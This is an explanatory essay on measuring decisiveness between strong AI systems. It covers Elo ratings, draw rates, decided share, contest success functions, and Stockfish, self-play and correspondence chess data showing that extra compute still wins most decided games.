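# Draws, ties and ceilings: does competition between leading AI systems become less decisive?

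## What makes a contest decisive?

People compare AI systems through contests. Two chess programs play a match, a person votes for the better of two chatbots' answers to the same question, or two models take the same test and someone compares their scores. Any of these can end without a clear winner, because chess games can be drawn, voters can call a tie, and two good models may both get nearly every question right. Such results are common among the strongest systems, which raises the question of how much an advantage in resources still helps.

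The resource at issue is mostly compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Its effect on a contest can be measured by how often anybody wins, or by who wins when somebody does. Suppose one of two rivals has ten times the compute of the other, most of their encounters end level, and the better-equipped side wins nine out of ten of the rest. The extra compute looks almost useless by the first measure and valuable by the second. It is easy to confuse the two when arguing about whether competition is becoming less decisive.

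### Expected score and the Elo rating

The usual measure for such contests is the chess rating system that Arpad Elo devised and the United States Chess Federation adopted in 1960. It is based on a player's expected score, which is the chance of winning plus half the chance of drawing. A player who wins half the games and draws the rest has an expected score of 0.75, the same as a player who wins three quarters of the games and loses the rest.

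The Elo formula ties the expected score E to D, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, 200 gives 0.76, and 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two sides' expected scores by ten. The formula can also be inverted to calculate the rating gap D from a match score E, expressed as a fraction of the available points: D = 400 × log10(E/(1 - E)).

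Researchers have applied this arithmetic to language models. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same formula for "arenas", websites where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *The Token Games* (2026), a benchmark in which models compete by setting each other puzzles, follows the chess convention and counts a draw as half a win for each side. Because the higher-rated side's expected score is more than half a point, a draw lowers its rating and raises the other side's, which brings the two ratings closer together.

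The formula has one unknown, D, but describing a game with three possible outcomes takes two numbers. A rating gap therefore determines the expected score, but not how much of it comes from wins and how much from draws. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) shows that Elo's updating rule nevertheless amounts to a particular model of draws, a special case of one that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970. In this special case, two equal players draw exactly half their games, and draws become rarer as the rating gap widens. Two systems that draw nine games in ten draw far more often than this model predicts. Their ratings can still match their average score, but are a poor guide to how many of their games end in wins or draws.

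### Win margin and decided share

Two other measures differ in how they treat draws. The stronger side wins with probability p, loses with probability q and draws with probability d, the draw rate. The win margin, p - q, is a fraction of all games, so draws count in it. The decided share, w = p/(p + q), is the stronger side's share of the games that have a winner, which leaves draws out.

The decided share is a side's chance of winning a contest that goes on until there is a winner. In *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, Edwards (2025) considers an older way of running chess matches, in which the players replayed a drawn game until somebody won. The stronger side can win at once, after one draw, after two, and so on, so its chance of winning the encounter is p + dp + d²p + ..., which adds up to p/(1 - d). Since 1 - d equals p + q, this is the decided share.

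A short piece of algebra connects the draw rate, the decided share and the expected score. A fraction 1 - d of the games have a winner, and the stronger side wins a fraction w of those, so p = (1 - d)w. Its expected score is then E = (1 - d)w + d/2. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

E - 1/2 = (1 - d)(w - 1/2)

The left-hand side is how far the stronger side scores above an even result. The win margin is twice that, so it rises and falls with the Elo gap. Draws shrink both, whatever happens to the decided share.

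Take a stronger side that wins 90% of the decided games, and vary only the draw rate:

| Draw rate | Wins, draws and losses in 100 games | Win margin | Expected score | Elo gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 90, 0, 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 382 |
| 50% | 45, 50, 5 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 147 |
| 90% | 9, 90, 1 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 28 |

The stronger side wins nine times as often as it loses in every row, but the last column alone makes the rivals in the bottom row look almost equal. The draw rate also limits the Elo gap. If nine games in ten are draws and the stronger side wins all the others, its expected score is 0.55 and its lead is 35 Elo points. Real matches come close to this pattern. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, give 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as an example of a convincing victory with a small Elo difference, which works out at about 60 points.

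The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a side that used to win 70 games in 100 and lose 30 now wins 27, loses 3 and draws 70. The contest has become less decisive by win margin, which fell from 0.40 to 0.24, but more decisive by decided share, which rose from 70% to 90%. This happens when draws replace more wins than losses, but a larger fraction of the losses than of the wins. Here they replaced 43 of the 70 wins (about three fifths) and 27 of the 30 losses (nine tenths).

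Statisticians disagree about which of the two is the right measure of strength. Edwards compares two records of 72 games. In the first, the players win 48 and 24 games and draw none. In the second, they win 32 and 8 and draw 32. If a draw counts as half a win, the score is 48 to 24 both times. Davidson's method, which takes the ratio of wins as the ratio of strengths, makes the better player twice as strong in the first case and four times as strong in the second. Edwards finds this undesirable because many draws between two players suggest that they are of similar strength. A record of 15 wins to 4 is less impressive if a long run of draws came before each win. That inference is natural for human players, but it is much weaker if the draws come from the game itself and would have happened between almost any two competent opponents.

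### How much is an advantage worth?

The formulas so far do not include compute. Economists could add it with a contest success function, which converts rivals' efforts or resources into their chances of winning. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews how these functions are used to study lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, wars and sport. It compares them to production functions, except that the output is a probability and each side's input lowers the other's chance of winning.

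The commonest version is the one that the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980. If one side puts in x and the other y, the first wins with probability

x^r/(x^r + y^r)

The chance of winning depends only on the ratio of x to y, and the exponent r sets how strongly. As r approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort has no effect. As r grows without limit, the side with more effort always wins, however small its lead. For a tenfold advantage, r = 0.1 gives a 56% chance of winning, r = 0.5 gives 76%, r = 1 gives 91% and r = 2 gives 99%. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, calls the corresponding quantity in models of conflict the "decisiveness parameter", and adds that success leads to more success, so one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless this parameter is fairly low.

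Tullock's function is closely related to the Elo formula. If the expected score follows Tullock's function with compute as the effort, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of exactly 400 × r Elo points, where r is the function's exponent. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) started from Elo ratings and reached the same expression. They trained many agents with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a board game by playing against itself, and had the agents play each other. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as a constant exponent implies. The exponent was 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, another game of placing pieces in a row, so ten times the compute gave a lead of about 220 points, or an expected score of 0.78.

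Playing strength rises faster with compute in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two sides of a board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found a gain of 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, which Neumann and Gros translate into an exponent of roughly 1.3. They do not know why the games differ, but mention the type of game and the neural network design as possible reasons.

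Jones sums up the Hex result with the rule of thumb that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. He notes that a very simple model gives the same figure. In this model, each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute draws twice as many numbers, so its chance of holding the highest is 2/3. These win probabilities follow Tullock's function with r = 1.

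In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for AI systems that make repeated attempts at a task and keep the best. If one side makes n independent attempts, the other makes m, and no two attempts ever score the same, then each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best. The side with n attempts therefore wins with probability n/(n + m). A side that makes ten times as many attempts as its opponent has a 400-point Elo advantage, whatever the distribution of scores.

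Actual agents did not follow that line. Liu and colleagues gave four coding agents fourteen open-ended problems and budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. They rated each agent against itself at different budgets. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in budget. At the largest budgets, with all the problems pooled, every agent gained less. These problems have no known best solution, so the agents had not simply run out of room to improve. An exponent measured over one range of compute may not hold over the next.

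Tullock's function also assumes that every contest has a winner. Economists have extended it to allow for ties, as *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) describes, but anyone applying the plain version to a game with many draws must choose whether it represents the expected score or the decided share. For the earlier pair, with a tenfold compute gap, a draw rate of 90% and a decided share of 90%, fitting the formula to the decided share gives r = 0.95. Fitting it to the expected score gives r = 0.07, which is close to an even lottery.

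Even a rough value of the exponent is hard to find for competition between companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models leading AI developers as rivals for a commercial prize, using a variant of the contest function that depends on the difference between their arrival dates. Gan sets the model's "contest sensitivity" at the value that makes the modelled companies put half their compute into research, so the value reflects an assumption about how hard they race rather than a measurement of how often the leader wins.

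### Three sources of flattening

A contest stops being decisive when a large difference in resources no longer changes the result. This can happen because the rules of the game allow no better result, the judge sees no difference between the two sides, or the test has no harder questions. These cases look alike on a chart but imply different things about the gap between the rivals.

No agent can do better at a board game than perfect play. In Connect Four, Neumann and Gros found that ratings rose steadily with neural network size until the agents came within about ten points of a perfect player, then levelled off. The same limit applies in Hex, which cannot end in a draw. Jones had each pair of agents play both colours equally often, and the best agents came out level with a perfect player on boards up to nine by nine. When both sides play perfectly, the first mover always wins, and since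 each side moves first half the time, each wins 50% of the games. But the limit is specific to each game, and the compute required to reach it in Hex grew sevenfold with each step up in board size, so two agents that are equal on a small board may be far apart in strength on a larger one.

What human judges are able or willing to notice can limit how decisive a contest is. In the three sets of arena votes that Tang and colleagues studied, roughly 30 to 40% of the votes were draws. A user who asks for the capital of France will get the same answer from a strong model and a mediocre one, and has no reason to prefer either. The user is right to call a draw, but the models still differ in ability, and a harder question or a more expert judge might reveal the difference.

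Tests with a maximum mark flatten for a related reason, which the theorem about repeated attempts can illustrate. The theorem assumes that two attempts never tie. Suppose instead that the test has a top mark and any single attempt has a 20% chance of reaching it. If one side makes 100 attempts and the other makes 10, the first is practically certain to get full marks, and the second gets them 89% of the time. So 89% of the contests are ties, and the side with 100 attempts wins almost all of the other 11%. Its expected score falls from 0.91 to 0.55, and the advantage of having ten times as many attempts falls from 400 Elo points to fewer than 40. However, its share of decided contests rises from 91% to nearly 100%.

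*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two developers' compute keeps growing, their scores on any measure with a fixed maximum, such as percent correct, will become arbitrarily close, even if one developer's compute grows much faster. The proof assumes that performance changes smoothly with compute and never falls as compute grows. But the same results can look quite different on a related scale that has no upper limit. A model that is right 99% of the time scores less than a point below one that is right 99.9% of the time, but makes ten times as many mistakes. That difference hardly matters to somebody who needs a single answer, but somebody who runs the model a million times a day would get ten thousand errors from the first model and one thousand from the second.

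## Why do stronger chess engines draw more often?

Two strong chess engines usually draw because neither makes a mistake that the other can punish. This explanation depends on chess being a draw when both sides play perfectly. Nobody has proved that, but most experts have believed it for well over a century.

### The value of a game

With unlimited time, anyone could determine how chess ends under perfect play by working backwards. They would first label every finished position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, then label the positions one move earlier. A position is a win for the player to move if any move leads to a position that player wins. Otherwise, it is a draw if any move leads to a draw, and a loss if every move loses. Repeating this step eventually labels the starting position, and that label is the value of the game.

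Chess has a fixed value, meaning its result under perfect play, because the game is finite, luck plays no part and both players see the whole board. *The fundamental theorem of finite games* (Hamkins, 2025) states that in any game of this kind, either one player has a winning strategy or both players have drawing strategies. Players generally credit White with a slight advantage for moving first, but perfect play can only lead to a win, a draw or a loss. If chess is a draw, White's advantage can only mean that Black is more likely to make a losing mistake.

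Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, solved checkers in 2007, after dozens of computers had worked on it for 18 years. "The starting position, assuming no side makes a mistake, is a draw," he told Scientific American (*Computers Solve Checkers*).

Chess remains unsolved. In September 2026 Elon Musk wrote that it "will be fully solved one day". Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, replied that in game theory, chess is solved only when someone has proved mathematically what perfect play from the starting position leads to. Romano (2026), in *How to program a never-losing chess engine*, describes an algorithm that would find a strategy for never losing, if one exists, but does not expect it to find one quickly.

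The case that chess is a draw under perfect play rests on experience. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts already accepted this conclusion. Yet 75% of the games in his 1886 title match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five championship matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes. If perfect play leads to a draw, a player loses only by making an error (a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one) that the opponent then exploits.

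### A model of two fallible players

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. Each side makes at most one serious error per game. A side wins if only its opponent errs, and otherwise the game is a draw. The chance of an error is inversely proportional to the square root of compute, so a side with 100 times the compute errs a tenth as often. If the weaker side errs in half its games and the stronger side has ten times as much compute, the stronger side's error rate is 0.50/√10, or about 0.158.

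If the weaker side's error rate is a and the stronger side's is b, the stronger side wins with probability a(1 - b), which is 0.42 here, and loses with probability b(1 - a), which is 0.08. The other 50% of games are draws. The win margin, a(1 - b) - b(1 - a), simplifies to a - b, so it equals the difference between the two error rates, 34 percentage points here.

If both sides then get 100 times more compute, the stronger side still has ten times as much as the weaker, but both error rates and the difference between them fall to a tenth of what they were.

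| Compute (weaker, stronger) | Error rates | Draw rate | Win margin | Decided share | Elo gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 10 | 0.50, 0.158 | 50% | 34 points | 84% | 124 |
| 100, 1,000 | 0.050, 0.0158 | 94% | 3.4 points | 77% | 12 |
| 10,000, 100,000 | 0.0050, 0.00158 | 99.3% | 0.34 points | 76% | 1 |

Very few games are now decided, but the decided share barely changes, so the lead matters almost as much as before to who wins those games. Once errors are rare, the two sides rarely both err in the same game, so the ratio of wins to losses is nearly the ratio of their error rates, which stays at √10 to 1 however much compute both sides have. In this limit, the decided share follows Tullock's contest function with r = 0.5, the same exponent that links errors to compute.

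If the weaker side had caught up instead, draws could be just as common, but each side would win half of the decided games. The share of decided games that each side wins can therefore help distinguish a ceiling from a closing gap.

The model also limits what any advantage can achieve, because even a perfect player cannot beat an opponent who makes no errors. If b is zero, the win margin is a, the weaker side's error rate. In the second row of the table, a tenfold lead in compute gives a margin of 3.4 points, and an infinite lead would give 5.

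Real games are more complicated than this, because players can make several errors in a game and a strong opponent sets problems that provoke them. Two engines may also share a blind spot, so that an error goes unpunished and the game looks flawless. The square root is also a guess. If some errors persisted at the same rate however much compute each side had, they would eventually outnumber all the others, and the decided share would fall towards 50%. If error rates fell faster than any power of compute, the share would rise towards 100%. Only matches between real engines can show how error rates change with compute.

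### What extra thinking time buys

A ply is one move by one side, and an engine's search depth is the number of plies it looks ahead. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the engine's developers, includes matches between copies of Stockfish with fixed search depths one ply apart. The copy searching 8 plies led the one searching 7 by 191 Elo points. The lead fell to 89 points for 12 plies against 11, and to 52 for 18 against 17. At depths below 8, leads ranged from 92 to 170 points with no clear trend.

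The gain from each extra ply falls with depth partly because a ply is not a fixed amount of compute. In one search from the starting position, Stockfish 18 examined about 500 times as many positions to reach depth 13 as to reach depth 3, but only about 27 times as many to reach depth 23 as to reach depth 13. Each extra ply added proportionally less work at greater depths, so a smaller gain is to be expected.

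Thinking time is a cleaner measure. In one match, Stockfish had 480 seconds a game plus 4.8 seconds a move, eight times as long as the copy of itself it played against. It won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, which is a lead of 218 Elo points and 99% of the games that weren't drawn. The developers list the match among their older Stockfish results, so it is better evidence of how thinking time works than of how the current version performs.

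Two other matches from the same collection kept the compute gap fixed and gave both sides more time, much like the thought experiment in the model. In each match, Stockfish ran on eight processor threads against a copy that ran on one.

| Time for the game, plus time per move | Wins, draws and losses | Draw rate | Elo gap | Decided share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s + 0.1 s | 1,606, 540, 15 | 25% | 327 | 99.1% |
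| 60 s + 0.6 s | 476, 521, 3 | 52% | 179 | 99.4% |

When the engines had six times as long to think, they drew twice as often and the Elo gap almost halved, but the side with more threads still won almost every game that wasn't drawn. The developers name the set of openings only for the longer match, so a difference in openings may explain some of the change in the draw rate. They also find that small speed improvements gain less in longer games, with a 1% speedup to Stockfish adding about 2.1 Elo points in ten-second games and 1.4 in one-minute games.

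In October 2021, the chess programmer Ed Schröder published matches on rebel13.nl in which eleven engines of very different strengths each played a copy of itself that had twice as long to think. The table below shows six of these engines, in games where one side averaged one second a move and the other averaged two. The decided share (w), which is a side's share of the games that weren't drawn, is calculated from Schröder's scores (E) and draw rates (d) using E - 1/2 = (1 - d)(w - 1/2).

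| Engine | Approximate rating | Draw rate | Elo gain from doubling | Decided share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 39% | 121 | 78% |
| Wasp 1.02 | 2900 | 46% | 120 | 82% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | 58% | 112 | 88% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 65% | 88 | 86% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | 76% | 52 | 81% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 84% | 38 | 84% |

From Fruit to Stockfish 14, the draw rate more than doubles and the gain from extra time falls by two thirds. The share of decided games won by the copy with more time shows no such decline. It lies between 78% and 88% for all eleven engines, and the strongest engine is in the middle of that range. Among strong engines, the copy with less time wins about one in six decided games. It would win nearly half if these engines drew because extra time had stopped making a difference.

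The fitted contest success function depends on the choice of measure. Tullock's exponent falls from about 1.0 for Fruit to 0.3 for Stockfish 14 when fitted to the expected score, but rises from 1.9 to 2.4 when fitted to the decided share. Compute has therefore lost most of its effect on the expected score but none of its effect on the decided share.

Schröder also repeated the matches at two seconds against four, four against eight, and eight against sixteen. Fruit still gained more than 110 points from each doubling. Dragon's gain fell from 52 to 43, 35 and 24 points as its draw rate rose from 76% to 92%. Stockfish 14 gained 38, 35, 15 and 24 points, an uneven series because the last two steps rest on a few dozen decisive games each. With sixteen seconds against two, Stockfish 14 had a decided share of 95% and Dragon had 93%. Both are lower than the 99% in the Stockfish developers' matches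 but still far above an even split.

More compute also raises the draw rate when the opponents are different engines. Schröder compared two editions of a rating list, one with engines running on a single processor core and the other with engines running on twenty. The seven engines he compared drew 39% to 51% of their games on one core and 58% to 65% on twenty.

An advantage in skill can produce the same lopsided record as an advantage in time. The self-taught AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match in 2017 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, as Terrie (2022) recalls in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*. Yet that score amounts to a lead of only 100 Elo points.

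### What better software buys

Engines can also make fewer errors without more compute. Each new version of Stockfish plays better than the last on the same hardware. Computer Chess Index (2026) has rated the versions under fixed conditions, using one model of desktop processor, one set of openings and three time limits.

| Version | Released | 8 s + 0.08 s | 60 s + 0.6 s | 144 s + 1.12 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
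| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

The gains were smaller in the second half of this period. Stockfish gained 377 points in the shortest games and 254 in the longest between versions 8 and 14, which were released a little under five years apart. It gained only 144 and 102 between versions 14 and 18, which were about as far apart.

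Stockfish improved more in fast games than in slow ones. From version 8 to version 18, it gained 521 points in eight-second games and about 350 at each of the two longer limits. The largest single jump, from version 11 to version 12, when Stockfish adopted a neural network to evaluate positions, was worth 168 points in the shortest games and 90 in the longest. A ceiling would produce this pattern, because the old version makes plenty of errors in a hurry that a better program can punish, but already avoids many of them when it has a minute or more. Developers running out of ideas could also explain the slowdown, but would not readily explain the difference between time limits, since they released the same program for all of them.

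Differences of ten points or so in these ratings mean little. Version 15, for instance, rates slightly below version 14.1 at the longest limit.

In very fast games, better software has had less effect on the value of extra time. Stockfish's developers gave successive versions 20% more time in games of five seconds plus 0.05 seconds a move. In games from one ordinary set of openings, the extra time gained version 7 33 points and version 15 26 points, a difference within the margin of error. At this speed, an engine still makes mistakes that a little more time can prevent.

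### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players can leave an engine running for days on a single move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use any software, and its standard time limit, which applied in the *World Championship 29 Final*, is 50 days for every ten moves.

Wins at this level have almost disappeared. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. The champion won 8 of 14 games in ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final* (ended 2005), 6 of 16 in its *World Championship 24 Final* (ended 2011), and 3 of 16 in the 29th final (ended 2018).

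Jon Edwards of the United States took the 32nd ICCF world title in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. He won one game when his opponent entered the wrong move by mistake, and the other against Steffen Bock, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum tally, lists 17 decisive games in the tournament, 13 of them losses by Bock. That leaves four wins in the 120 games that didn't involve him. The Spectator counts only one ordinary win among those 120 games. On either count, about 97% or more of them were draws.

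The next final had 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). All 120 games that did not involve Dronov were draws. The ten players who won against him drew the rest of their games and now share the title. The 34th final is still in progress. As of August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them drawn (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Some of the remaining games may still have a winner, since players can agree to a quiet draw early, while a game that somebody is trying to win takes longer.

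These results cannot show how much a lead in compute helps, because the finalists probably do not differ much in compute. Jon Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, writes that most players can afford powerful desktop machines and use the same engines, opening databases and endgame tables that give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. But equal resources alone do not lead to draws. In the model above, two equal players who each err in half their games draw only half the time. To draw practically every game, equal players must make very few errors that their opponent can exploit. When Edwards checked his old games with modern engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had been proud of.

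In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards denied that the best computers had simply prevailed. He said the new opening moves and long-term plans in his recent games were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He believes that engines are still weak at long manoeuvres behind a fixed pawn structure, and he tried to exploit this in the final against Sergey Osipov. He planned to make Osipov advance one pawn, square by square, until Black's position collapsed. The pawn had three squares to go, and forcing it onto the first took 37 moves. Forcing it further would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 such moves. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn on move 119.

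If Edwards is right about engines, some correspondence draws contain errors that neither player's software detects. A draw rate near 100% shows that the opponents cannot beat each other, but it doesn't prove that they play perfectly.

### Has extra time stopped helping?

Engines that search 14 plies ahead can still play decisive games, although Schröder recalls a claim from the 1990s that every game would be a draw once the top engines reached that depth. In the Stockfish developers' tests, a copy of Stockfish that searched 15 plies led one that searched 14 by 67 Elo points.

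A later, more specific forecast came from Kai Laskos in the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, no later than July 2017. Laskos predicted that at a rating of 3700 to 3800 on CCRL, a rating list for chess engines, doubling the thinking time would gain nothing and the engine Komodo would draw every game against itself. The data under discussion pointed that way, as the gain fell steadily from 144 points to 51 over eight successive doublings. Another member fitted a curve that put the next four gains at 33, 20, 11 and 7 points.

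The forum member duncan wondered whether it would take 30 years to reach such search depths. By November 2020, a little over three years later, Stockfish 12 had a CCRL rating of about 3700 in fast games on eight processors and had lost only 13 of 1,390 games.

Extra thinking time still helped at about that level. Schröder used Stockfish 14's results against itself to estimate that it played at a rating of 3565 with one second a move and 3679 with sixteen. The last doubling, from eight seconds to sixteen, added 24 points, with a draw rate of 89%. Schröder's ratings come from a different list, so they are only roughly comparable to CCRL ratings.

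A larger test by Stockfish's developers extends the comparison to longer games. Stockfish 14 played Stockfish 17, which always had one minute, from a set of three-move openings. Stockfish 14 trailed by 72 points when it had one minute, by 19 when it had four, and by 7 when it had eight. Doubling its time from four minutes to eight therefore gained it 12 points, over roughly 72,000 games at each setting.

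Laskos's forecast that doubling the thinking time would gain nothing was wrong, but it comes closest to the truth when current engines start from the normal opening position. In *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, Uski played Stockfish 17.1 against a later development version without prepared openings. With 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98 of 100 games were draws. With twice that time, all 100 were. Both sides had equal time, so these matches do not measure the gain from doubling it, but the error model can put a rough limit on that gain. A hundred draws in a row are compatible with a true rate of decisive games as high as 3%. At that rate, two equal players each err in about 1.5% of their games, so even a perfect opponent would beat either of them by only 1.5 points in 100 games, a lead of about 5 Elo points.

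By then Laskos had withdrawn the forecast as too general. When another member brought up Stockfish 12's rating in 2020, he replied that the value of doubling the thinking time depends on the openings, the pool of opponents and how the rating formula treats draws, so no single rating marks the point where extra time stops helping. He had also given up the idea of a maximum rating for a perfect engine. A complete table of perfect moves would never lose from a drawn position, but it would rank all drawing moves equally, whether or not they set a trap. Against fallible opponents it might win less often than an imperfect engine that sets traps, and so have a lower rating. He no longer worried that draws would end engine chess, since match organisers can start games from positions that favour one side.

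## Does a high draw rate hide the difference in strength?

A high draw rate can hide much of the difference in strength between two engines, and changing the openings is enough to reveal it. Two versions of Stockfish played two matches of one-minute games. The newer version led by 72 Elo points when the games started from ordinary openings, and by 164 when they started from openings that favoured one side.

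### Two versions of Stockfish, two sets of openings

These matches come from an experiment in *Useful data*, in which Stockfish's developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14, a version about three years older. The engines played in game pairs. Both games in a pair start from the same opening, but the engines swap colours for the second, so each gets the better side once. A pair is level, at one point each, if both games are drawn or each engine wins one.

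The developers used two sets of openings. The balanced set consists of three-move openings that give the two sides roughly equal chances. The biased set consists of Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO), which give one side, nearly always White, a clear advantage. The engines played 35,840 pairs under each set of conditions.

| Openings | Time for the game, plus time per move | Pairs won, level and lost by Stockfish 17 | Level pairs | Share of decided pairs won | Elo gap |
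| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 10 s + 0.1 s | 19,151, 16,073, 616 | 45% | 96.9% | 108 |
| Balanced | 60 s + 0.6 s | 13,475, 22,234, 131 | 62% | 99.0% | 72 |
| Biased | 10 s + 0.1 s | 28,889, 6,509, 442 | 18% | 98.5% | 165 |
| Biased | 60 s + 0.6 s | 30,376, 5,269, 195 | 15% | 99.4% | 164 |

Stockfish 14 did not catch up with Stockfish 17 when the engines had six times as long to think. The first two rows make the contest look less decisive because the engines finished level more often and the Elo gap shrank by a third. But Stockfish 14's pair wins fell by almost four fifths, from 616 in the short games to 131 in the long ones, while Stockfish 17's fell by less than a third. Stockfish 17 went from winning 31 pairs for each one it lost to winning 103.

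In the last two rows, decisiveness does not fall by any measure except Elo, which changes by one point, within the margin of error. Stockfish 17 won 81% of all pairs in the short games and 85% in the long ones. If the engines had become nearly equal at the longer time limit, a different set of openings would not have produced that result.

### How a biased opening produces winners

An engine evaluates a position with a number, which is positive if White is better. Stockfish used to express this number in pawns, so +1.00 meant an advantage worth one pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, an evaluation of 1.00 now means that the better side has a 50% chance of winning a one-minute game between two equal copies of the engine. At 0.00, a draw is almost certain.

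From a balanced opening, a player can make several slightly inferior moves and still draw. An opening near 1.00 has no such margin, because one imprecise move may end the winning chances of the side with the advantage or lose the defender the draw. Small differences in skill that would not have affected a balanced game can therefore decide the result.

In a simple model of a game pair, the opening favours White and Black never wins. The stronger engine wins with White with probability a, and the weaker engine wins with White with probability b. The stronger engine wins the pair if it wins with White and draws with Black, which has probability a(1 - b). It loses the pair with probability b(1 - a). These are the same formulas as in the earlier model of two fallible players, with a pair in place of a single game.

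In the invented examples below, the stronger engine's odds of winning with White are always nine times the weaker engine's, and only the opening changes.

| Opening | a | b | Pairs won, level and lost in 100 | Elo gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slight advantage | 8.3% | 1% | 8.3, 90.8, 0.9 | 13 |
| Between a draw and a win | 75% | 25% | 56.3, 37.5, 6.3 | 89 |
| Almost winning | 99% | 91.7% | 8.3, 90.8, 0.9 | 13 |

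In all three rows, the stronger engine wins nine pairs for each one it loses. The Elo gap is much larger in the middle row because fewer pairs are level. Too much bias shrinks the gap, as too little does. In the last row, most pairs are level because each engine wins with White.

Biased openings could not separate two perfect players either. Every opening has a fixed result under perfect play, so each player would win with the better side of a winning opening and draw a drawn one. These openings produce decisive pairs only because engines still make mistakes in difficult positions, much as harder questions can separate two language models that both get full marks on an easy test.

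The ordinary Elo gap has a ceiling in these matches. If Black never wins, even an engine that wins every pair scores only 1.5 points out of 2, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. Black rarely wins from UHO openings. Stefan Pohl, who created them, lists 120,000 engine games in which White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. In the Stockfish experiment, the newer engine won both games in 9% of the short biased pairs but only 4% of the long ones, which helps explain why its Elo lead stayed the same even though it won more pairs.

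### Why the games have to be scored in pairs

Counting individual games from biased openings is a poor way to judge which engine is stronger, because many of the wins go to whichever engine had the better side. *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (Guier, 2025) discusses a test of a development version of Stockfish against Stockfish 17. The development version won 1,605 games, lost 1,012 and drew 2,285, so it won 61% of the decided games. When the games are counted in pairs, it won 773 pairs, lost 183 and tied 1,495, so it won 81% of the decided pairs.

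The difference comes from pairs in which each engine won once. The totals imply 829 such pairs, a third of all pairs. Each adds a win and a loss to the count of games but gives no evidence of which engine is better. For biased openings, the share of decided pairs is therefore more informative than the share of decided games.

Stockfish's developers have a rating for this purpose, which they call "normalized game pair Elo". It leaves out level pairs and counts a pair won 2-0 twice:

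rating = 100 × log10((2 × pairs won 2-0 + pairs won 1.5-0.5)/(2 × pairs lost 0-2 + pairs lost 0.5-1.5))

In the one-minute games from balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 1,196 pairs by 2-0 and 12,279 by 1.5-0.5. It lost 131 pairs by 1.5-0.5 and none by 2-0. With 2-0 results counted twice, the ratio of wins to losses is 14,671 to 131, or about 112, which gives a rating of 205. A ratio of ten gives 100 points on this scale, so its points are not interchangeable with ordinary Elo points.

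The developers say the rating barely depends on the choice of openings. They tested it further by giving Stockfish 14 more time, while Stockfish 17 always had one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move.

| Time for Stockfish 14 | Elo gap, balanced openings | Elo gap, biased openings | Pair rating, balanced openings | Pair rating, biased openings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 72 | 164 | 205 | 221 |
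| 4 minutes | 19 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| 6 minutes | 12 | 63 | 68 | 69 |
| 8 minutes | 7 | 46 | 48 | 50 |

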